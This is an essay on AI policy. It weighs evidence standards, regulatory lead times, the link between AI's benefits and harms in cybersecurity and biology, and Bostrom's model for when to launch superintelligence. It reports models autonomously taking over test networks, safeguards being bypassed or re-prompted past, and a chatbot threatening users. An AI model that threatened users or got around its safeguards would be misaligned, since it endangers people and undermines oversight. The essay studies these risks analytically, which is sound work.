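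Energy companies may share the blame with over-cautious regulators. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which the economists take as evidence that these companies influenced policy. The delays also kept older, less safe reactors running longer, so part of the precaution made accidents more likely.

Governments regulated nuclear power in response to accidents that had already happened, so it is not an example of regulating before the evidence comes in. Waiting for demonstrated harm wouldn't have stopped them from overlooking the deaths from coal smoke, which were spread across millions of people and much harder to notice than the accidents.

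Cigarettes are a clearer case of acting too late. Researchers in Britain and the United States published large studies linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950. The US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964, and cigarette packets carried a warning from 1966. Congress took cigarette advertisements off radio and television in 1971, but it didn't give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco products until 2009. Smoking among American adults fell from 42% in 1965 to 18% in 2012. Even so, the Surgeon General's 2014 review attributed 20 million American deaths since 1964 to smoking. If faster action had prevented one in twenty of those deaths, it would have saved a million people.

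Ignorance explains little of the delay in acting on smoking after 1964. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence", although the Surgeon General had already supplied such evidence. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay action, later concluded that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

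People who argue about AI tend to cite cases that support their views, and a handful of cases can't show whether acting too early or too late is the more common mistake. These cases are also less useful for understanding catastrophes than smaller disasters. A country that regulates cigarettes forty years late can still save many smokers, but no law can repair an irreversible catastrophe.

### How much evidence to demand

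In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to reduce future dangers from advanced AI, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, had urged the veto, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should go beyond existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with other computer systems. For example, if a poisoner can already find instructions for making a poison with a search engine, a rule that stops a chatbot from providing them would protect almost nobody while still burdening the developer.

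In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a high standard of proof can stop governments from getting the evidence they need. They think the existing evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings.

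Companies also decide what outsiders learn. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies even have a reason not to investigate, because lawyers can use an engineer's written warning against them in court. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice against putting such warnings in writing. If the law required every developer to document risks, companies would no longer gain an advantage by staying ignorant.

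Casper and colleagues' solution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules. They propose 15 measures, including a public register of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

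One objection to the proposal is that it would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. Another objection is that the reports would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

Whether process rules need less evidence depends on how much harm the rules themselves do. Suppose a suspected danger would cause 100 units of harm if real. A ban that prevents all of that harm but does 20 units of its own is worthwhile if the danger is more than 20% likely to be real. A reporting rule that does 0.1 units of harm and has a one-in-fifty chance of preventing the danger's harm is worthwhile above 5%. But if the reporting rule does 1 unit of harm, it is worthwhile only above 50%, so it needs stronger evidence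 than the ban. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models "practically negligible". That seems right for a short form, but it is less obvious for an independent assessment that could delay a release.

Their comparison with tobacco is also weaker than it looks. They place the cancer doctor's 1965 testimony and a 1990 paper opposing climate action beside Lofgren's letter on AI, and invite readers to guess which is which. The texts are strikingly similar, but the 1965 demand for evidence was unreasonable because strong evidence already existed, whereas in 2024 there was much less evidence that AI could cause mass casualties. The evidence on AI has since grown unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes criminals and state-linked attackers using AI in real operations, but evidence about dangers from future abilities still comes largely from models, laboratory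 studies and theory.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues take a third position. In their 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, they called for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy" and set four milestones, such as a classification of risks and research on the marginal risk of each. Casper and colleagues found the milestones too vague to use and warned that opponents of regulation could use them as an excuse. They also objected that five of the seventeen authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

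*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani and nineteen co-authors, Science, 2025) argues that evidence should shape policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence, for instance through testing before release and monitoring afterwards. One co-author is Arvind Narayanan, who with Sayash Kapoor had dismissed attempts to estimate the probability of disaster from AGI as "not meaningful". The paper's position is close to that of Casper and colleagues on process rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among international AI researchers, also asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers that generates evidence.

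The remaining disagreement is mostly about costly substantive rules. Waiting for demonstrated harm before imposing them is reasonable if the danger would start small and leave time to respond. For a catastrophe, waiting would mean acting too late, so policymakers have to accept weaker evidence, such as laboratory results and near misses. How weak that evidence can be depends on what the rule costs and how much danger it removes.

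### When work must begin

Even convincing evidence is of little use if it arrives too late to act on. Suppose a government needs four years to build an agency that can test AI systems, and the danger will arrive in 2034, with a clear warning in 2032. If the government waited for the warning, the agency would not open until 2036. To have the agency ready in time, the government would have to start by 2030, two years before the warning.

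In general, when the lead time is longer than the warning time, work must begin before the warning by at least the difference between the two.

Nobody in 2030 would know that the danger was due in 2034. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. An agency begun today would then have a 60% chance of being ready before it does, while one begun only after the warning would have none, because it would always open at least two years late.

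These delays are realistic, since, as Winter and Bullock point out, it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. Governments that start only when the risks are unmistakable will probably have missed the best time to act. If METR's assessment of Anthropic really was a warning of a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, it gave about one year's notice. Work on an agency that takes four years to set up would have had to begin in late 2023, about when Britain and the United States announced their first AI safety institutes.

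Governments can do some of the work before a warning and the rest after it. Suppose hiring experts and passing the necessary law take two of the four years. If a government does both now and builds the laboratories after the warning, the agency will open just in time. But if officials then spend a year arguing about whether the warning is genuine, the agency will open a year late. To allow for that delay, the government would have to finish three of the four years' work before the warning.

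## How AI's benefits and harms are linked

A government that prepares before it has a warning may have to restrict some AI. How much benefit it loses depends on how closely the harms and benefits are linked. One way to judge this is to compare the share of the harm that a restriction prevents with the share of the benefit that it removes. For example, a rule that prevents 80% of the harm from an AI system and removes 5% of the benefit is worthwhile if the expected harm is more than about 6% as large as the expected benefit. If the rule removed 75% of the benefit, the expected harm would have to be more than about 94% as large.

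### Four links

People who say that AI's benefits and harms are inseparable may mean any of four things.

People who say AI's benefits and harms are linked may mean that the same capability can be used for both, as with skill at finding flaws in software. This is the strongest kind of link, because removing the capability removes both uses. The link is weaker when the harmful use also requires something else, such as a laboratory.

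People who say AI's benefits and harms are linked may mean that the same general progress produces both. Translating a contract and breaking into a network are different skills, but training that makes a model reason better can improve both. The link is tight during training but much looser afterwards, when the developer can refuse to help with break-ins and still translate contracts.

Delay also postpones benefits and harms together. A halt to all new models would hold back both future medicines and future weapons, and could lead to many deaths. But people would keep the models they already have, which are still producing new benefits. In spring 2026, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own software within three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). A halt to new models would not have stopped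 that work. However, a delay only postpones the danger unless people use the time to prepare.

Finally, AI may protect people from dangers that would exist without it, such as pandemics and war. Nick Bostrom argued this in a 2002 paper quoted in *Differential technological development*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum. He accepted that superintelligence has its own dangers but thought people would have to face them eventually, so "getting superintelligence early is desirable because it would help diminish other risks". For example, he argued that a superintelligence could shorten the dangerous period between the first self-copying nanomachines and the defences against them, whereas nanomachines would do little to make superintelligence safer.

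The weak point of Bostrom's argument is its assumption that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If another decade of research would make it much safer, building it early adds a risk that the argument leaves out. AI can also add to the dangers it is supposed to reduce. If AI-designed vaccines halved a 2% yearly risk of a severe pandemic, but AI also added one percentage point by letting more people make dangerous pathogens, the risk would still be 2%. For war, it is hard to say even whether AI would help or hurt. This is therefore the weakest of the links between AI's benefits and harms. Much of the protection may also come from tools that don't need superintelligence, such as better vaccine design.

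### One skill for attack and repair

Cybersecurity is the best field for testing how closely AI's benefits and harms are linked when both come from the same capability, because people have used the same model for attack and defence and counted the results.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

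*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy made the model better at both repairing software and attacking it, though Anthropic had not set out to make it good at attacks. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model one evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete, working attack by morning.

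For a short time before April 2026, AI was good at finding software flaws for defenders to fix but bad at turning them into attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, found 112 flaws in the Firefox browser, all of them real, but in several hundred attempts it turned flaws of this kind into working attacks only twice. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In February, a regulator could have let everybody use the best model for defence without helping attackers much, but by April this was no longer true.

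Carlini and colleagues work for the company that made Mythos Preview, so outside tests matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave the model a set of hacking exercises. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it in a simulated company network, where a full takeover takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had weak security, and no one was defending it during the attempts.

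OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a level similar to Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests within weeks. AISI increasingly sees such skills as a by-product of general progress, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a developer can't easily make a model much better at programming without also making it much better at cyber attacks.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

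Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access at launch, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. OpenAI was preparing a similar limited release, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

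By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The reports were recent, and a typical repair took two weeks, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

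After almost five months, few of the flaws had been fixed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's total of 26,153 findings with its public ledger, which listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, or 1.6% of the total. Most of the rest were waiting for a person to check them. Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, also found that Claude had overrated the danger, rating 91.5% of the flaws that could be compared as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

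Besides doubting the repairs, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust claims they can't check. AISI's tests only partly address these objections, because they support what Anthropic said about attacks but did not measure how well Mythos searches ordinary software for flaws.

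Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead eventually, as they did with earlier tools that search for flaws automatically, but accept that attackers could gain first. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is more worried. He thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, so attacks will probably grow as automated defences struggle to keep pace. However, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates by September, and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

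### The tests of December 2026

The network that Mythos Preview took over in April was an easy target, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weak path deliberately left for the model to find.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into the Zero Energy test network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about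 $50. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond to an intrusion, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

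A bank can't infer from the result whether its own network would survive. But in about seven months, models went from 3 successes in 10 attempts on a weak network to 12 in 12 on a strong one. The lack of a security team can't explain that improvement, because the weak network had none either. AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical". OpenAI uses that rating for a model that can, without human help, attack many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal.

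The same figures are good news for a defender who acts on them. A company could pay a few hundred dollars to have such a model attack a copy of its network, then close the routes it found, though a single missed route would be enough for an attacker. The case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government has been testing frontier models in its own cyber defence.

### Biology has an extra step

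A model that understands how proteins and viruses work could help design either a medicine or a pathogen. By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and found that they far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

Biology work involves more than answering questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus.

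Few people completed the main sequence of tasks, roughly four (5.2%) in the group with AI and five (6.6%) in the group without it. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

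That range includes both a slight hindrance and a large help, so the trial doesn't show that AI is harmless in a novice's hands. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026. The trial does show that a model can contain far more knowledge than its user can put into practice. A model can produce a complete, working attack on software because the attack is itself software, whereas making a pathogen also takes a person with equipment, materials and practical skill.

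This loosens the link in biology, because trained scientists who design medicines already have the laboratories and skills that most would-be attackers lack. It also gives governments places to intervene other than the model itself. For example, they can require companies that make custom DNA to check what they are selling and to whom. The link would tighten again if robots or commercial laboratories could do the practical work for anyone who asked.

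However, a mistake would be harder to correct than in software. Maintainers needed about two weeks to fix a serious flaw, while a new vaccine takes months at best. A weaker link can therefore still justify stricter precautions.

### Giving defenders a head start

Staged access gives a powerful model to a few trusted users before everyone else. This weakens the link between AI's benefits and harms by letting defenders use the model before most attackers can. It works when the trusted users can act quickly. Mozilla could fix its own browser and send the new version to its users, so it removed 271 flaws before most attackers had a model that could find them.

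A head start for defenders fails when similar models reach everyone before the defenders have finished. The main cause is open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that they trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reported that a Chinese model whose weights came out in November had matched a tightly controlled Anthropic model from June on three new test networks. Neither model solved AISI's hardest network. The gap had roughly held at five months, but a much more dangerous level of skill was now free to download. The Chinese model refused none of AISI's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight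 AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

The value of a five-month head start for defenders depends on how fast they fix flaws. Exposure can be measured by adding up the months that attackers can use each flaw before it is fixed. If defenders fix a set of flaws at a steady rate and finish in eight months, having the model five months before attackers get an equally good one removes about 86% of the exposure there would have been if everyone had received it at once. If the repairs take five years, the head start removes only about 16%. The case of open-source maintainers looks closer to the five-year one, because they had fixed so few of Anthropic's findings after almost five months.

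Staged access also leaves out some who may need the help more than Microsoft does, such as rural hospitals and volunteer programmers. In October Anthropic replaced its fixed list of partners with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for. This helps more defenders, but each additional user increases the risk of admitting an attacker or losing a password.

### Blocking some uses, or building narrower systems

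Developers can instead give everyone the model and block particular uses. Filters check what people ask and what the model answers, and the company can ban users who repeatedly attempt blocked uses. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with such safeguards, despite its "Critical" rating, so people could use it for other purposes. This approach suits cases where different skills come from the same general progress, because a filter against computer break-ins needn't affect translation or medicine.

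It suits cybersecurity itself less well because an attacker and a defender may ask the same question in the same words, so a filter that stops most attackers will also stop many defenders. Anthropic accepts this, so it gives approved security professionals models that block less.

Filters can also fail outright. AISI found in 2025 that people could get around the safeguards of every model it tested. Its results for the Astra models don't show whether OpenAI's newer safeguards are better, because AISI turned those safeguards off for the tests. Safeguards on an open-weight model hardly matter because anyone can remove them. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking exercises, the testers asked again.

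A system that can do only one thing needs fewer filters. DeepMind's AlphaFold helps biologists by predicting the shapes of proteins, and it can't break into a network or write a threatening letter. Narrow systems avoid the harms that come with general progress, but the one skill they have can still be harmful. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) that their company's system for designing medicines could propose 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours, including some known chemical weapons, though they didn't make any of them.

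Narrow systems may also be unable to provide some benefits. Mythos Preview became good at repairing software because it became better at coding and reasoning in general. Nobody has shown that a model trained only to repair software could do as well.

### Protective technologies first

Nielsen (2024) traces the term "differential technological development" to Bostrom's 2002 paper. The idea is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Most of the benefits can survive because the aim is to change the order of inventions rather than stop them.

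In *Differential technology development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink, Anders Sandberg and colleagues use climate change as their model. Governments that supported low-emission energy changed which technologies matured first and so reduced the harm from economic growth. The researchers suggest advancing three kinds of technology: defences, such as vaccines; safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous; and substitutes, such as solar panels in place of coal plants.

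In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, adds a political condition by calling for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", usually shortened to defensive acceleration. He is enthusiastic about technology in general but fears that superintelligent AI, built in the wrong way, could bring doom or permanently take power away from people. A defence that depends on one company or government controlling everybody else would still leave the risk of people losing power.

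Clean indoor air fits both versions of the idea. Filters that remove viruses protect people from natural and engineered diseases. They are useless as weapons, and a school can install them without anyone's permission. A government could pay for millions of them without knowing when transformative AI will arrive.

Cybersecurity is a poor fit for the idea of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Repair did come before attack in early 2026, but nobody had planned that order, and it lasted about two months. The idea works only if people can tell in advance which technologies are protective and can influence when they arrive, and Anthropic could do neither in this case. Sometimes the protective technology depends on the dangerous one, as when defenders need a model that can attack in order to find out what to repair. Research meant to make AI safe can also make it more capable.

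Buterin's condition makes the problem harder, because giving the best defensive model to everyone includes the attackers, while giving it to only 50 organisations lets one company decide who is protected. Nielsen also points out that markets don't automatically reward protective technology. For example, a school pays for its air filter, but many of the people who avoid infection because of it never enter the school.

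### When safety and innovation conflict

Safety and innovation often need not conflict. Firefox is a better product with 271 fewer flaws, and a company that trusts its software can do more with it. Chatbot filters that block requests for help with pathogens barely affect people who use the chatbot to write letters.

Preventing AI's harms conflicts with gaining its benefits when a measure has to hold back a whole model. Mythos Preview scored higher on a range of programming tasks than any earlier model, but Anthropic kept it from ordinary programmers because it could also carry out cyberattacks. Even if the decision was right, those programmers lost the help the model could have given them.

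The conflict between benefits and harms is sharper for open-weight models. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and nobody else can later change or withdraw it. AISI uses open weights in some of its own safety research. Open-weight models are also cheap. One of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. A ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models would give up these benefits while it lasted. Without a ban, each release permanently gives that model's skills to anyone who wants them. Developers can't avoid this choice by using filters or lists of approved users, because both work only while the developer controls the model.

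In other cases, the conflict between AI's benefits and harms depends partly on how money is spent. Anthropic offered $100 million of free use of its model and $4 million to the organisations that support open-source security. Some of that free use will have gone into writing fixes. But by May flaws had become easy to find, and a shortage of people to check and fix them was holding defenders back. Paying more maintainers would make a five-month head start more useful without further delaying anyone's access to a model.

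## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe

Anthropic deprived ordinary programmers of some help with their work by keeping Mythos Preview from them. Keeping superintelligence from everybody could do far more harm, because about 170,000 people die every day, and a machine that could cure disease and ageing might save most of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs those deaths against the chance that the machine kills everyone, and calculates how long people should wait before launching it.

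Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal illness who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette stays safe, while everyone alive today will die eventually unless medicine improves a great deal.

In the paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later. Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct, and he warns that his results don't by themselves support any policy.

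### Launch now or never

Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73. Suppose also that launching superintelligence either fails and kills everyone at once, or succeeds and holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If it succeeds, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

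If the chance of failure is x, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years of life. That is more than 40 years whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, people would have 140 years left on average, even though nine times out of ten they would all die today.

The bound depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence extended remaining life from 40 years to just 60, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the bound would be 67%.

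One forum critic thought Bostrom was calling a 97% risk acceptable. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only under what conditions life expectancy rises, and that it leaves out much that matters, including how people feel about risking their lives. It also leaves out the possibility of launching later, when the machine might be safer.

### How long to wait

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, so people who survive the launch live another 1/m₁ years on average. Let p be the risk that a launch kills everyone, and suppose safety research makes p fall at a steady rate k.

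Waiting a little longer has two advantages. The launch becomes safer, which adds life expectancy at a rate of kp/m₁, and people live through the wait itself, which adds one year per year. The disadvantage is that some people die before the launch and miss the long life it would probably have given them, a loss of m₀(1 − p)/m₁ per year. Life expectancy is highest when the gains and the loss are equal:

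kp/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

If the annual death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it, and the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls at a rate of k = 0.1 a year, each year of delay initially adds 70 years of life expectancy by reducing the risk and removes 17.5 through deaths before launch. As the risk falls, further delay reduces it by less, and people who die before launch lose more expected life. The gains and losses balance when the risk reaches about 19%, after about 9.5 years. Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 900, although about a fifth of the people alive at the start die before launch.

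Bostrom's Appendix A contains the same formula, solved for the launch date. His table gives a wait of 9.4 years for this case because he defines progress as a 10% cut in the risk each year, or k = 0.105.

The table below shows his waits for other cases, with the launch risks that follow from the formula.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
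|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. Very fast progress shortens it because the machine soon becomes safe enough, and very slow progress shortens it because people would die while waiting for little improvement. With no progress at all, the formula gives the same 97% bound as the choice between launching now and never launching. If the risk stayed at 95%, launching immediately would still give the longest average life.

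A critic on the forum worried that anyone who repeated the calculation each year would get the same answer, "wait three years", and never launch. That would happen only if safety stopped improving. The formula sets a level of risk at which to launch, and the risk will eventually fall to that level as long as research keeps lowering it.

Hitting the best date exactly also matters less than the precise figures suggest. In the example with a 50% starting risk, waiting 20 years instead of launching on the best date would lower life expectancy by only a tenth, to about 807 years, and would cut the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to 7%.

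The death rate is a bigger problem. At 2.5% a year, about 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die next year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or just under 0.8%. Forty years may be the right average for the time people have left, but most of their deaths are decades away, while the model applies the 2.5% rate from the first day. This makes a short wait look much deadlier than it is.

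The formula still works if the death rate changes over time, as long as m₀ is the rate at launch. With k = 0.1, a death rate of 0.8% gives an acceptable risk of about 7%. The people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so the acceptable risk will rise. In the example, if their death rate reaches 1.2% after 16 years, that is the right time to launch, at a risk of about 10%. Correcting this assumption alone lengthens the wait by more than six years.

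The answer also varies greatly between people. Someone with a 10% chance of dying each year would do best to launch at a risk of catastrophe of about 50%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide, so launching now would put them in danger without immediately lowering their death rate. If they care only about living a long life, they should wait until ageing begins to raise that rate.

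All these calculations assume that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom also considers faster progress once researchers have the finished system to study, which leads him to favour a short pause late in development. He considers tests that reveal how dangerous the system is as well.

### Impatience and caution

Many people care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it. Bostrom tries discounting future years of life at 3% a year, so that a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as this one. Adding the discount rate to k + m₀ in the formula lowers the acceptable risk. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3.

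Discounting affects the choice between now and never much more. It reduces the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore applies only to people who care as much about their lives in the year 3000 as about their lives next year.

Superintelligence might also make life better, which is a reason to launch it sooner. In the discounted case, the best wait would fall from 11.3 years to 6.7 if life afterwards were twice as good, and to 4.1 if it were ten times as good. Impatience then shortens the wait rather than lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life soon. With life twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% reduces the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

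If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year and people discount the future at 3% a year, no improvement in life, however large, would justify launching while the risk is above about 34%. Above that level, a short delay raises people's chance of living to enjoy the improvement, and a larger improvement makes that chance more important.

Most people are also cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics in which doubling a person's remaining years makes their life only about 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is worth about a sixth less than refusing it. If people are this cautious and life after launch is twice as good, the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the risk at launch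 is about 21%.

Caution has only a moderate effect here because Bostrom applies these estimates to lives far longer than anyone has lived. People may value such lives differently. Someone who thought 1,400 years of life were only twice as good as 40 should refuse any immediate launch with a risk above 50%, even without discounting.

### Counting people who are not yet born

If everyone dies, humanity also loses every later generation. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) takes the impersonal view and shows that even a very long delay can be worthwhile in theory if it makes extinction less likely.

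Suppose a civilisation could flourish for a billion years. Delaying its start by 10 million years would lose 1% of its future, about as much as adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction. Somebody who gives all present and future lives equal weight should therefore accept a delay of millions of years to make superintelligence one percentage point safer. Everyone alive today would die during the wait, but they are a tiny share of all the lives being counted.

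This argument assumes that waiting is safe. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers together have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk. A delay that reduced the risk of extinction from superintelligence by one percentage point would then be worthwhile only if it lasted less than about ten years.

A state risk lasts as long as people remain in a situation, such as the risk of nuclear war while countries have nuclear weapons. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from making a change, such as launching superintelligence, and ends when the change is complete. Delaying the change may reduce the step risk, but people face the state risk for longer.

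A simple 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, compares the cost of delay with the risk of catastrophe. If h is the yearly hazard of extinction from other causes, humanity has the best chance of survival if it launches AI when the risk of catastrophe from launching is h/(k + h). This is Bostrom's formula, except that it replaces a person's death rate with the hazard to humanity and assumes that no danger remains after a successful launch.

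With h = 0.1% and k = 0.1, the acceptable risk on the impersonal view is about 1%, and it takes 39 years for the risk to fall that far from 50%. Under Bostrom's assumptions about existing people, launching the same machine would be acceptable at a risk of 19%, after 9.5 years. Most of the difference comes from whose survival counts, since an individual is far more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct. If the yearly hazard from other dangers were ten times as great, at 1%, the impersonal view would also favour a fairly early launch, at 9% risk after about 17 years.

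These figures suggest that a government or company that cares mainly about its own survival will launch sooner than is best for humanity. For example, a government that fears defeat in a war may think it has much less time left than humanity does.

### Wealth in exchange for risk

Bostrom weighs the danger of superintelligence mainly against longer life. In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) begins by weighing the danger against greater wealth. In his model, a planner who wants the greatest total well-being decides how many years to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone in any year. The danger ends once the planner stops using the AI.

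Suppose that the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. The planner should continue as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because each 1% risk of losing everything brings 10% more consumption. Suppose also that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while their lives remain just as valuable.

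When the planner should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under one common assumption, that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the planner should use the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as before, and accept a 33% chance of extinction over that period.

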